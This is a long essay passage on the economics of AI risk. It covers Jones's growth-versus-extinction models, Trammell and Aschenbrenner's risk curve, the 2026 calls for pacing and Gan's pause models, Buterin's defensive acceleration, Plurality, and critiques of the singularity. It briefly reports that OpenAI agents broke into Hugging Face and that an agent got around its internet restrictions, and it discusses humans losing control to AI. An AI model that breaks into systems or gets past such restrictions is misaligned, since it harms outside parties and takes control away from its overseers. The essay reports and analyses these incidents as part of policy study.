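The economist Charles Jones asks how much danger a society should accept in return for higher living standards. In the simpler model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, consumption per person grows at a rate g while the AI runs, and each year there is a chance δ that everyone dies. After T years people switch the AI off, and the survivors keep their higher consumption for ever. If c is consumption at the start and u is the welfare that people get from it, the best T maximises

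exp(−δT) × u(c × exp(gT)).

The first factor is the chance of surviving. The second is welfare after T years of growth. Write C for consumption at that point. Running the AI slightly longer brings a gain proportional to g × C × u′(C), where u′(C) is the welfare from one more unit of consumption, at a cost proportional to δ × u(C). People should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

u(C) / (C × u′(C)) = g/δ.

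The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States today, because a typical estimate values a year of life at $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. The ratio rises as people get richer, since extra goods matter less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If consumption starts at 1, utility u(C) and the value of a year of life both equal 6 + ln C, which is 6 + gT after T years. If growth (g) is 10 per cent a year and the yearly risk of death (δ) is 1 per cent, g/δ is 10, and solving 6 + 0.1T = 10 gives 40 years. By then consumption would be about 55 times its starting level, but the chance of having died would be 1 − exp(−0.4), or 33 per cent.

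If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, g/δ falls to 5, which is below the starting value of 6, so people should never switch the AI on. Jones says he made up both risk figures. Nobody knows the risk well enough to say which is closer, so the useful result is how much the answer changes between them.

The answer also depends on how quickly the value of extra wealth declines. Economists measure this with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. With a coefficient of 2, welfare in Jones's model is 7 − 1/C, where C is consumption and equals 1 today, so Americans already have 6 units of welfare out of a maximum of 7. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, the best plan is then to run the AI for only 4.5 years, during which consumption rises by 57 per cent and the total risk reaches 4 per cent. With a coefficient of 3, the best plan is to run it for 2.4 years, at a total risk of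 2 per cent.

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly danger with a single risk that everyone dies when the AI starts. He compares adopting the AI with an economy that grows at 2 per cent a year and whose people live for 100 years on average. The AI might raise growth to 10 per cent or, in a "singularity", give everyone infinite consumption at once. It might also halve the death rate, which would raise average lifespans to 200 years. The largest risks worth taking are:

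| Benefits of the AI | Risk aversion 1.01 | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

For people with a risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger one, because they do not lose value as extra consumption does. Jones discounts future welfare at 1 per cent a year and adds the 1 per cent death rate. Halving the death rate cuts the combined rate from 2 to 1.5 per cent, which makes the future worth a third more and would alone justify a 25 per cent risk.

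Caring more about the future can raise or lower the largest acceptable risk. If Jones lowers the discount rate from 1 to −0.45 per cent, the largest acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent at a risk aversion of 2. But if the AI also halves the death rate, the same change in the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent. The discount and death rates then add up to 0.05 per cent with the AI and 0.55 per cent without it, so the future with the AI is worth about eleven times as much.

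The 91 per cent figure depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever, which is why it seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*. A society that cared equally about all future years could wait a century for longer lives and lose almost nothing, if the wait made the AI safer. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* adds pauses to his model. In results from code that its author corrected in August 2025, some pause was best in certain cases.

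Jones's model, like Bostrom's 2026 model, treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Jones recognises that many would disagree and might want more caution. The poor also have more to gain from growth than the rich, so people could accept every number in the model and still disagree about when to stop.

### Growth as a way out of danger

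In Jones's simpler model, people are perfectly safe once they switch the AI off. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) assume instead that existing technology could already destroy humanity. Under that assumption, halting technological progress leaves people facing the same risk every year, which makes catastrophe certain in the long run.

They first suppose that the yearly danger depends only on the level of technology. To get the total danger, they multiply the yearly danger at each level by the number of years society spends there, then add the results. As in Jones's example, forty years at 1 per cent a year give a 33 per cent chance of catastrophe. If society grows twice as fast and crosses the same levels in twenty years, the chance falls to 18 per cent. A burst of growth may therefore lower the overall risk even if it makes the next few years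 more dangerous.

Faster growth helps only if a safer period lies ahead. If the danger never falls towards zero, a temporary burst of growth makes no difference, because catastrophe will come eventually at either speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that wealth could bring the danger down. While people are poor, they accept risky technologies in order to consume more, but as they grow richer they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. The danger could therefore rise and then fall, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve" after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar curve for inequality. In the 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate with the least total risk is usually above zero and may well be high. Any society growing more slowly than that could become richer and safer by speeding up.

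The result is weaker for dangers that come from making a discovery. If each experiment in a series has some chance of killing everyone, doing them sooner doesn't change the total risk, and only cancelling some of them would lower it. Building the first superintelligence looks more like such an experiment than like living with nuclear weapons for decades, although a superintelligence could also remain dangerous for as long as people used it.

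The simplest version also requires every kind of technology to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which this fails. Suppose that better safeguards make the danger of any given technology fall in proportion to 1/(1 + t)², where t is the number of years from now, and that nothing can speed up these safeguards. If the danger from new technology grows more slowly than 1 + t, the total danger is finite and humanity might survive. If it grows faster, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

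AI policy could resemble this example if laws and institutions improve at a pace independent of AI progress. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that they are far too slow. He observes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If safety research and legislation continue at their usual pace while AI speeds up, the benefit of passing quickly through a dangerous period may disappear.

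Wealth may also fail to make societies cautious. A critic in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that fear of conquest can drive spending on weapons and other dangerous technology no matter how rich people are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise says that a lack of coordination could keep risk from falling. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model assumes a single planner who balances safety against consumption for everyone. A government that expects its rival to keep building may have much less reason to choose safety, even if both countries would prefer to slow down together.

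### The calls for pacing in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted governments to have a way of slowing AI down before deciding whether to use it. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324, including Amodei, Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

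Amodei argued more directly for slowing down in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) summarises his argument that slower gains in capability could add a year or two for testing AI systems, understanding how they work inside and making them pursue the goals their developers intend. Amodei also argued that today's models make such research far more productive than it was a few years ago. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists his proposals as outside evaluators working within the companies, coordination across the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match that commitment.

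The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested rules that a government could impose. Gan describes four of them:

- a temporary pause in improving the most advanced systems, with all computing power going to customers
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, for example 70 and 25 per cent
- a delay, for example of nine months, before companies may use new models in their own AI research
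- a limit on the existential risk that each company may create, for example 1 per cent a month, as judged by outside assessors

A risk limit of 1 per cent a month is less strict than it sounds. A company that reached the limit every month would run an 11 per cent risk over a year, and several companies might do so at once.

Companies also paused some of their own work in 2026. After its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI halted part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. In September, OpenAI paused further training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions, as the Press Trust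 of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

President Trump has refused to slow the industry, as the Associated Press reported at the end of September in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). But his administration had already held up particular products. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Such restrictions affect the pace of research only indirectly, since a company can keep training models that it cannot yet sell.

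### Rivals, deadlines and badly run pauses

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing consensus among AI developers that progress may soon need to slow, but that no company can slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage. The pauses of 2026 suggest that a company can stop some work for weeks after an accident, but they are not good evidence that it could stop for a year while its competitors continued.

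A pause can also make the world less safe if it lets a careless rival go first. Suppose the leading company is six months ahead and could launch now with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, while its rival would launch with a 30 per cent risk. If six more months of safety work would cut the leader's risk to 7 per cent, waiting is worthwhile. Another six months might cut it to 5 per cent, but the rival would have launched by then, so a company acting alone can benefit from a pause only while its lead lasts.

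An agreement between the companies or their governments would allow a longer pause, provided each side could check what the other was doing. Inspectors could detect large amounts of computing power and might distinguish training from serving customers. Gan notes that inspectors would find it harder to tell safety research from work on stronger models. A rule that reserved computing power for safety would therefore be easier to evade than a ban on all large training runs.

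Gan's own model assumes that the leading AI company can delay only until a rival catches up. It covers the period in which AI would advance from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost every mental task. The AI Futures Project judges that this would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75 per cent chance that humans would permanently lose control. It also estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so Gan allows at most 12 months of delay, or 30 months in all.

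Gan then limits the risk of catastrophe in any month to about 5 per cent. Without extra protection, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous. Safety research would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. Each halving would take 2.9 months even if the company put all its computing power into the work, so the research would take about 17 of the 30 months available. But if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both the limit and the deadline.

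In one plan that works, the company does only safety research for the first year. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so the company would have four times as much by the end of that year. It could then develop AI at the original speed with an eighth of its computing power, instead of the half needed at the start, and use the rest for safety research. This plan meets both conditions if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. At that level, it leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, but customers would get no service for 30 months. If the company could be sure of the full assumed productivity, 7.5 months of safety research would be enough, and customers would lose only 4.1 per cent of the value of five years' service.

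A pause does much less good if nobody learns from it. Gan considers a rule that cuts the share of computing power for stronger models from 50 to 7.7 per cent, which extends the 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people are exposed to each dangerous system for longer. A complete stop for the first year would still lower the chance by 4.7 points, because the company would resume with more computing power and pass through the most dangerous stages faster. That benefit could disappear if rushing made each advance more dangerous. The AI Futures Project shares Bostrom's worry about a sudden jump when a pause ends.

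The effect of a pause also depends on when it starts. If the company pauses for the first 12 months, moves the computing power meant for stronger models to safety research and then resumes at the original speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 per cent. A pause that starts in about month 17 or later would do more harm than good, because the existing system would already be dangerous and there would be little later risk left to prevent.

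Bostrom's 2026 plan puts the pause late, but before anyone makes full use of the finished system. In Gan's model, dangerous systems stay in service throughout the pause. Gan considers a case in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and half of what researchers learn at the start becomes useless by then. In that case, the best time to begin a one-year pause moves to the tenth month, but the chance of catastrophe is still 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for pausing at the start.

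## The case for steering which technologies come first

People can speed up vaccines without speeding up weapons, and some writers think the choice of which technologies to speed up matters more than the overall pace. Most models of managed growth leave out this choice because they treat technology as one quantity that moves faster or slower. In Ord's comparison, for example, vaccines and weapons both arrive sooner. Bostrom named the selective approach "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on existential risks, proposing that societies hold back dangerous technologies and hasten beneficial ones, especially those that protect people against other technologies.

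In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom conjectured that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually acquire every important capability that is possible. If so, they can't avoid a dangerous invention for ever, but they may be able to develop protection against it first.

Suppose that in ten years amateurs will be able to engineer pandemics, that a complete defence will follow five years later, and that each year in between carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. The total risk is about 10 per cent. Bringing both inventions forward by five years leaves the risk unchanged, because the gap stays the same. Doubling the speed of all research halves the gap and cuts the risk to about 5 per cent. This is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument for growth. Bringing only the defence forward by five years removes the risk.

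The same reasoning can favour speeding up a technology. Bostrom argued in 2014 that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology, because a safe superintelligence could help control nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe.

### Detection before the pathogen

In *d/acc* (2025), an essay named after his version of accelerationism, Ethereum blockchain co-founder Vitalik Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Sewage monitoring and social media analysis have already stopped two earlier outbreaks, but this virus spreads further. Scientists sequence it, and the next day a software update lets people's pocket air testers recognise it. Instructions for making a vaccine in any modern medical facility follow within weeks. Most people rely on the filtered air in buildings. About 60 per cent also wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at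 home if they test positive. The outbreak is over in two months. In the world of twenty years earlier, the disease might have been five times worse than Covid.

Buterin gives no infection rates, but an example shows how the layers work together. Suppose each infected person would normally infect four others. Filtered air halves that to two. If the 60 per cent who follow the rule pass the virus to nobody, the average falls to 0.8. An initial 1,000 cases then lead to 800 more, then 640, and about 5,000 in all. Either measure alone would leave the average above 1 (2 with filters, 1.6 with testers), so the outbreak would keep growing. With neither, the fifth round of infections would add more than a million cases.

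The order matters because nobody can refit the world's buildings in the few weeks after an outbreak begins. The testers respond within a day only because people already carry them. Filters and sewage monitoring also work against natural diseases and are of little use to an attacker. Some other research done in the name of defence is less safe. Scientists have made viruses more dangerous to study them, and Buterin thinks such work may have caused the Covid pandemic.

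### Why defence might favour free societies

Buterin set out his general position in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a 10,000-word essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. He agrees with Andreessen that delay is harmful. On a chart of life expectancy over the past century, the two world wars appear as brief dips in an enormous rise. But he doubts that pursuing profit will lead people to the right technologies, and he wants them to choose deliberately. The "d" in d/acc can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. The researcher Michael Nielsen observed in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that the essay combines ideas people often think conflict, so neither "slow down" nor "go faster" describes it.

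A technology favours defence if it makes protecting people easier than attacking them, where "attack" includes hacking and fraud as well as war. Fewer people get hurt when defence is easy, and Buterin argues that small communities can also govern themselves. When attack is easy, he says, people fight until the strongest party rules, or they accept a protector who becomes their ruler. His examples of places that favoured defence are Switzerland and the highlands of Southeast Asia, where mountains kept armies out, and he contrasts them with the open Eurasian steppe.

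He sees the same effect in ordinary policy. Governments that can produce vaccines quickly have less reason to restrict the people who spread a disease. Secure software reduces the pressure to invade everyone's privacy to catch a few hackers. Good tools for blocking abuse and exposing scams reduce disputes over censorship.

Some historical examples suggest that defence favours freedom, but there are counterexamples. Afghanistan's mountains have helped defeat several invaders without making most Afghans free. Medieval castles were excellent defensive technology, and they helped lords dominate the peasants nearby. Buterin rejects castles as a model for this reason. Defence therefore favours freedom only if ordinary people control it, so his argument depends heavily on decentralisation.

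He divides defensive technology into four areas:

| Area | Threats | Technologies he wants sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | War and broken supply chains | Solar power, batteries, satellite internet, self-sufficient settlements on other planets |
| Biological | Natural and engineered diseases | Air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, sewage monitoring, cheap tests, open-source vaccines |
| Cyber | Theft, hacking and other attacks where it is easy to agree who the attacker is | Secure chips, hardened operating systems, blockchains, zero-knowledge proofs |
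| Information | Falsehoods and scams, where people may disagree about who the attacker is | Community Notes, prediction markets, warnings built into digital wallets |

A zero-knowledge proof lets people prove one fact, such as their citizenship, without revealing anything else about themselves. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, attaches a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum approve of the correction. Prediction markets let people bet on future events, and the prices serve as forecasts.

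Several of these technologies come from Buterin's own industry. He also admits that calling some of the information tools "defence" is a stretch, since they mostly help well-meaning people to agree. The physical and biological technologies are easier to justify as defence. For instance, the collapse of supply chains would probably cause most deaths in a nuclear war, so a town that can produce its own power and food is safer whoever starts the war.

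### Plans that depend on a small group

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin complains of "far too many plans to save the world" that give a few people extreme power and hope they use it wisely. He thinks AI makes such plans more dangerous. Emperors could not watch every distant province and needed soldiers willing to carry out their orders, but AI could do the surveillance and obedient robots could replace the soldiers. OpenAI served more than 100 million customers with about 500 employees, and Buterin fears that a political elite of that size could control a whole country. Its opponents would have nowhere to regroup, so its rule might last forever.

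He also thinks central authorities can be dangerous themselves. *d/acc* blames the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. It also quotes Bostrom's scenario in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that constantly uploads sound and video for machines to check. Bostrom used the scenario to show what preventing some future catastrophes might require.

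Buterin asked his followers on three platforms whether they would prefer one body to have a ten-year monopoly on advanced AI or everyone to wait ten years for it. A majority chose the delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them. The polls were small and the respondents were self-selected, so the results are weak evidence of wider public opinion, but they suggest that people who generally like technology may still prefer a delay to a monopoly.

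Spreading AI among many developers does not fully reassure Buterin either. It took deliberate effort for Ethereum's users to cut the share of its most popular client program from above 70 per cent to under 45 per cent, and superintelligent rivals might be much harder to keep in balance. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he discussed why faster-than-exponential growth would let the leader take over.

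Suppose two developers follow the same path and one is a year ahead. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always twice as capable. If capability is instead proportional to 1/y, where y is the number of years left before it becomes infinite, the leader's relative advantage grows. The leader is only 11 per cent more capable when it has nine years left and the follower has ten, but it is eleven times as capable when it has 0.1 years left and the follower has 1.1.

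Buterin proposes that people eventually merge with AI, first through tools that keep a person involved at every step, then through links between brains and computers, and perhaps finally by uploading minds. He thinks humans who stayed separate from superintelligent machines would at best become their pets. The first people to merge might gain great power over everyone else, so he wants an open-source movement to lead the work.

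### The debate between Buterin and Verdon

Buterin and Verdon debated their positions in 2026 on a podcast from a16z, the venture capital firm Andreessen co-founded. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* contrasts e/acc with d/acc, which it describes as the view that acceleration without care risks losing control. According to a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), they discussed whether anyone can or should steer AI progress, the risks of concentrated power, and how open source and decentralisation affect who benefits.

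Verdon's theory that thermodynamics favours civilisations which capture more energy implies that people have little scope to steer technology. Buterin's essays offer counterexamples. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that damaged it, and solar panels became cheap after decades of public concern about the climate had led engineers and governments to work on them. Solar panels can fit Verdon's theory because they capture energy. The ozone agreement is harder to explain with the theory, because countries gave up useful chemicals for the sake of safety.

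Accelerationists generally trust competition to select good technologies. Buterin wants many people to steer, including engineers who choose what to build and donors who choose what to fund. He is wary of detailed regulation because it quickly becomes outdated. For example, California's bill SB 1047 would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, but soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for a reported $6 million.

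Buterin prefers liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause without requiring officials to list the permitted inventions. Users of an AI system would be liable, as would the companies that build it or offer it as a service. *d/acc* also includes the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks while causing a catastrophe, which would give hospitals and laboratories a reason to improve their security. But liability is much weaker against the worst outcomes. Buterin concedes that it largely wouldn't apply to armed forces, and no court could award damages after human extinction.

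The two men are closer on concentrated power. Verdon has long opposed leaving AI to a few companies or governments. Both men favour open source, but Buterin thinks it is not enough. Releasing a powerful model to everyone breaks a monopoly, but if the model helps attackers more than defenders, frightened people may turn to a new protector. Open release also does nothing to stop AI systems from taking power from humans in general.

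Open source spreads some kinds of power better than others. A student and a large company can download the same model, but the company may be able to run a million copies of it and train a better one. Publishing models therefore weakens a company's control over what other people may do with AI, without removing the advantage of owning most of the chips.

### Plurality and the 6-Pack of Care

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and the economist Glen Weyl offer a more explicit alternative to the singularity. In *Plurality* (2024), written with many contributors, they call for technology that helps people to cooperate across their differences. Tang had used the word in 2016, in a job description written as a poem. It answered the slogan "the singularity is near" with the reminder that "the Plurality is here". Tang and Weyl do not expect progress to lead to one superior intelligence.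 They hope that societies will become more capable by making better use of the many kinds of people they already contain. (The philosopher Yuk Hui likewise defends a variety of technologies rooted in different cultures.)

Taiwan tried one such tool, Polis, in its 2015 consultation on the taxi company Uber. Participants voted on short statements and added their own, but they could not reply to one another. The software grouped people who voted alike and then looked for statements that different groups supported. Suppose there are two equally large camps. One statement is supported by 90 per cent of the first camp and 20 per cent of the second, while another is supported by 55 per cent of each. A simple vote would rank the two statements equally, but software of this kind ranks the second higher. Buterin also praises Polis in *My techno-optimism*, and he considers d/acc compatible with Plurality.

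Tang later worked with the Oxford researcher Caroline Green on the "6-Pack of Care", which applies similar ideas to AI. Five of its elements adapt the political theorist Joan Tronto's account of good care. The sixth, symbiosis, calls for AI systems that belong to particular communities. Tang compares them to kami, the spirits of particular places in Japanese tradition. An AI that looked after one river would have no purpose beyond that river and no reason to keep running once it was no longer useful.

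| Element | What it asks | What it would require in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Find out what people need before setting goals | Regular consultation that also reaches people who don't use the system |
| Responsibility | Make commitments that others can rely on | A contract naming who must answer for each kind of failure |
| Competence | Do the work well and safely | Tests before release, records open to inspection, and a way to undo mistakes |
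| Responsiveness | Let those who receive the care judge it | Appeals with deadlines and the power to change the system |
| Solidarity | Make cooperation easier than domination | Common standards that let people take their data and leave |
| Symbiosis | Keep each AI local, limited and temporary | Caps on its data and computing power, and a plan for shutting it down |

Most of these requirements are familiar from well-run public services, which makes them more practical than a plan to give a superintelligence the right values once and for all. Conflicts between communities are harder to handle. An AI that serves farmers upstream might drain the water that another AI protects for a fishing village downstream, so the two communities would need a court or a treaty. A community can also mistreat its own minorities, and a loyal local AI might help it do so. The right to leave gives some protection,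 but people cannot always afford to move.

The six elements also don't explain what would stop someone from building an AI without limits. If such a system could outcompete the local ones, the communities would have to prevent it from being built or defend themselves against it. Plurality might make that easier by helping them agree, but it would still need the kind of defensive technology Buterin wants.

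### Whether anyone can tell defence from offence

Sewage monitoring is clearly defensive, but general-purpose AI is much harder to classify. A model that finds flaws in software can help engineers repair them and thieves exploit them. Buterin accepts that the boundary is blurred and that a technology's role can change over time. He compares the idea of defence to the idea of freedom, which remains useful even though people argue about whether taxes reduce it. This is a reasonable argument for the principle, but it helps less with AI, because the most powerful technology is one of the unclear cases.

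Developers can still influence who uses a model first. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and an AI model finds 900 of them in one search. Defenders who get the model early can repair those 900. If the model always misses the same 100 flaws, an attacker who uses it later will find nothing. If each search instead misses a random tenth of the flaws, the attacker will find about 90 of the remaining 100. Two more searches by the defenders would have left about one. But a head start helps only if users install the repairs, and many organisations take months or years to do so.

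The same model could favour defenders in software and attackers in biology. If it could design both a virus and a vaccine, both sides would have their designs at about the same time. But the virus would then spread by itself, while somebody would have to manufacture the vaccine and deliver billions of doses. Faster research would add to the attackers' advantage if it sped up design more than construction, because defences such as air-filtering systems have to be built.

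Buterin also distinguishes AI tools, which respond to a person at each step, from agents that pursue goals on their own. This distinction may guide developers better than the one between offence and defence, because it depends on how a system works rather than what its users intend. But companies want agents because they save labour. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were the kind of system Buterin had advised against building.

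### Whether anyone can choose the order

Technological determinists doubt that people can choose which inventions come first. In a 2025 essay, *The Future of AI Is Already Written*, the AI company Mechanize argued that technologies arrive when the necessary knowledge and incentives exist, regardless of what anyone prefers. Simultaneous inventions support this view. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent documents for a telephone on the same day in 1876, so the telephone would probably have arrived at about the same time without Bell.

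Jan Kulveit, one of the readers who criticised Bostrom's surgery comparison, has argued against determinism that a civilisation acting deliberately could choose which technologies to develop. Inventors competed to develop the telephone and nobody tried to stop them, so its history doesn't show what would happen if governments agreed to hold an invention back. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Kulveit's reply shows only that such a choice is possible. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and large plants, whereas anyone who obtains a finished AI model can copy it.

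Determinism is a stronger objection to holding dangerous technologies back than to bringing protective ones forward. Buterin himself says that slowing progress cannot work for ever, because whoever cheats gets ahead. Competition is much less of an obstacle to spending more on defence. It may leave defence underfunded, because the owner of a building pays for the air filters while much of the benefit goes to visitors and the people they would have infected. Public money can then make protective technologies arrive much sooner. Regulators authorised the first Covid vaccines within a year of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence, when new vaccines had usually taken many years.

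The environmental successes in *My techno-optimism* are less encouraging when applied to superintelligence, because people repaired the damage from smog and ozone loss after seeing it. A superintelligence that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn from the mistake. Differential development requires people to pay for protection against a harm that has not yet happened, and voters and investors are often reluctant to do that.

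There may also be too little time to develop defensive technologies, which Buterin found the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay. If AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, air filters and secure software will not be ready, so people would have to slow the dangerous technology as well. In *d/acc* he says that if liability proved too weak, he would support the means to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. He believes a year of emergency work could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work.

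One version of Buterin's proposal would put a special chip in industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer devices. The hardware would keep running only if it received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the three bodies could not shut down one country's hardware and spare another's. But any one of them could stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, or threaten to refuse in order to win concessions on something else. This would give a few officials the kind of power Buterin distrusts, though they could only stop AI, not direct it.

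## Reasons to reject both acceleration and management

Some critics think the dispute over hurrying, managing or steering a singularity is badly posed. Some doubt that a singularity will happen, and others doubt that the word means anything. A third group argues that nobody could tell whether the result was good, and a fourth denies that technology has a single path along which societies can only go faster or slower. A person could accept any one of these objections and reject the rest.

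### Whether intelligence would keep compounding

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human-level general intelligence. He doubts that a long period of accelerating growth would then leave them as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such claims need very strong evidence, and he finds little.

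Chalmers relies on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a matching gain in skill at designing intelligent machines. Suppose each machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent. After 100 generations, the newest machine is nearly 14,000 times as intelligent as the first. But if each gain is only nine-tenths of the previous one (10 per cent, then 9, then 8.1), no machine ever reaches 2.7 times the intelligence of the first.

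Chalmers's evidence is that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. For example, Alan Turing could design a computer, while an average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this example comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He also argues that the example conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

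Thorstad expects gains to shrink because good ideas become harder to find, just as the fish left in a pond are the hardest to catch. Between 1971 and 2014, chip-makers kept up Moore's law only by spending vastly more on research, because research became about an eighteenth as productive. Bottlenecks also limit gains. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process but cannot improve the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster.

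Growth in computing power has also not brought proportional gains in performance. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

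Whether a gain looks linear depends on the scale. Every 400 points on the usual chess rating scale multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad invited his critics to find a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and there is now a good candidate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) recorded how long skilled people need for tasks that AI models complete with a 50% success rate. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A task that takes twice as long is not necessarily twice as hard, so this does not show that intelligence itself is doubling.

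Diminishing returns do not rule out an explosion either. Suppose AI systems do all the research and work twice as fast each time their ability doubles. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last and the first takes 12 months, the second takes 9 months and the third 6.75. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. If each doubling instead takes 2.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19. The outcome depends on whether research capacity grows faster than the problems get harder, which researchers can try to measure.

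### Measuring the feedback in 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, attempt this measurement. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding staff and computing power. In their model, this happens when

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI capability) > 1.

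Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1 per cent. The return to research is growth in algorithmic efficiency relative to growth in research effort. They set this factor at 1 because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. On this index, the third factor is about 6.5. The product therefore exceeds 1 if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15. From the speed-ups engineers report, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents launched.

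The loop is therefore about 60 per cent as strong as it would have to be for progress to run away. If a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms helps AI systems find a further 0.6 per cent, which helps them find another 0.36 per cent, and so on, the total approaches 2.5 per cent. Progress is still much faster than it would be without the feedback.

The conclusion could easily change because the inputs are rough. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If that is right and the other figures stay the same, the threshold falls from 15 to about 7 per cent, which is below the estimated 9 per cent. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold instead, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

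Reported speed-ups also vary widely. Technical workers in a 2026 survey estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic put the figure at about 4 times for its Claude Mythos Preview model. Lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but more code does not always mean more discoveries. These measures show increases, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of them wrote that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

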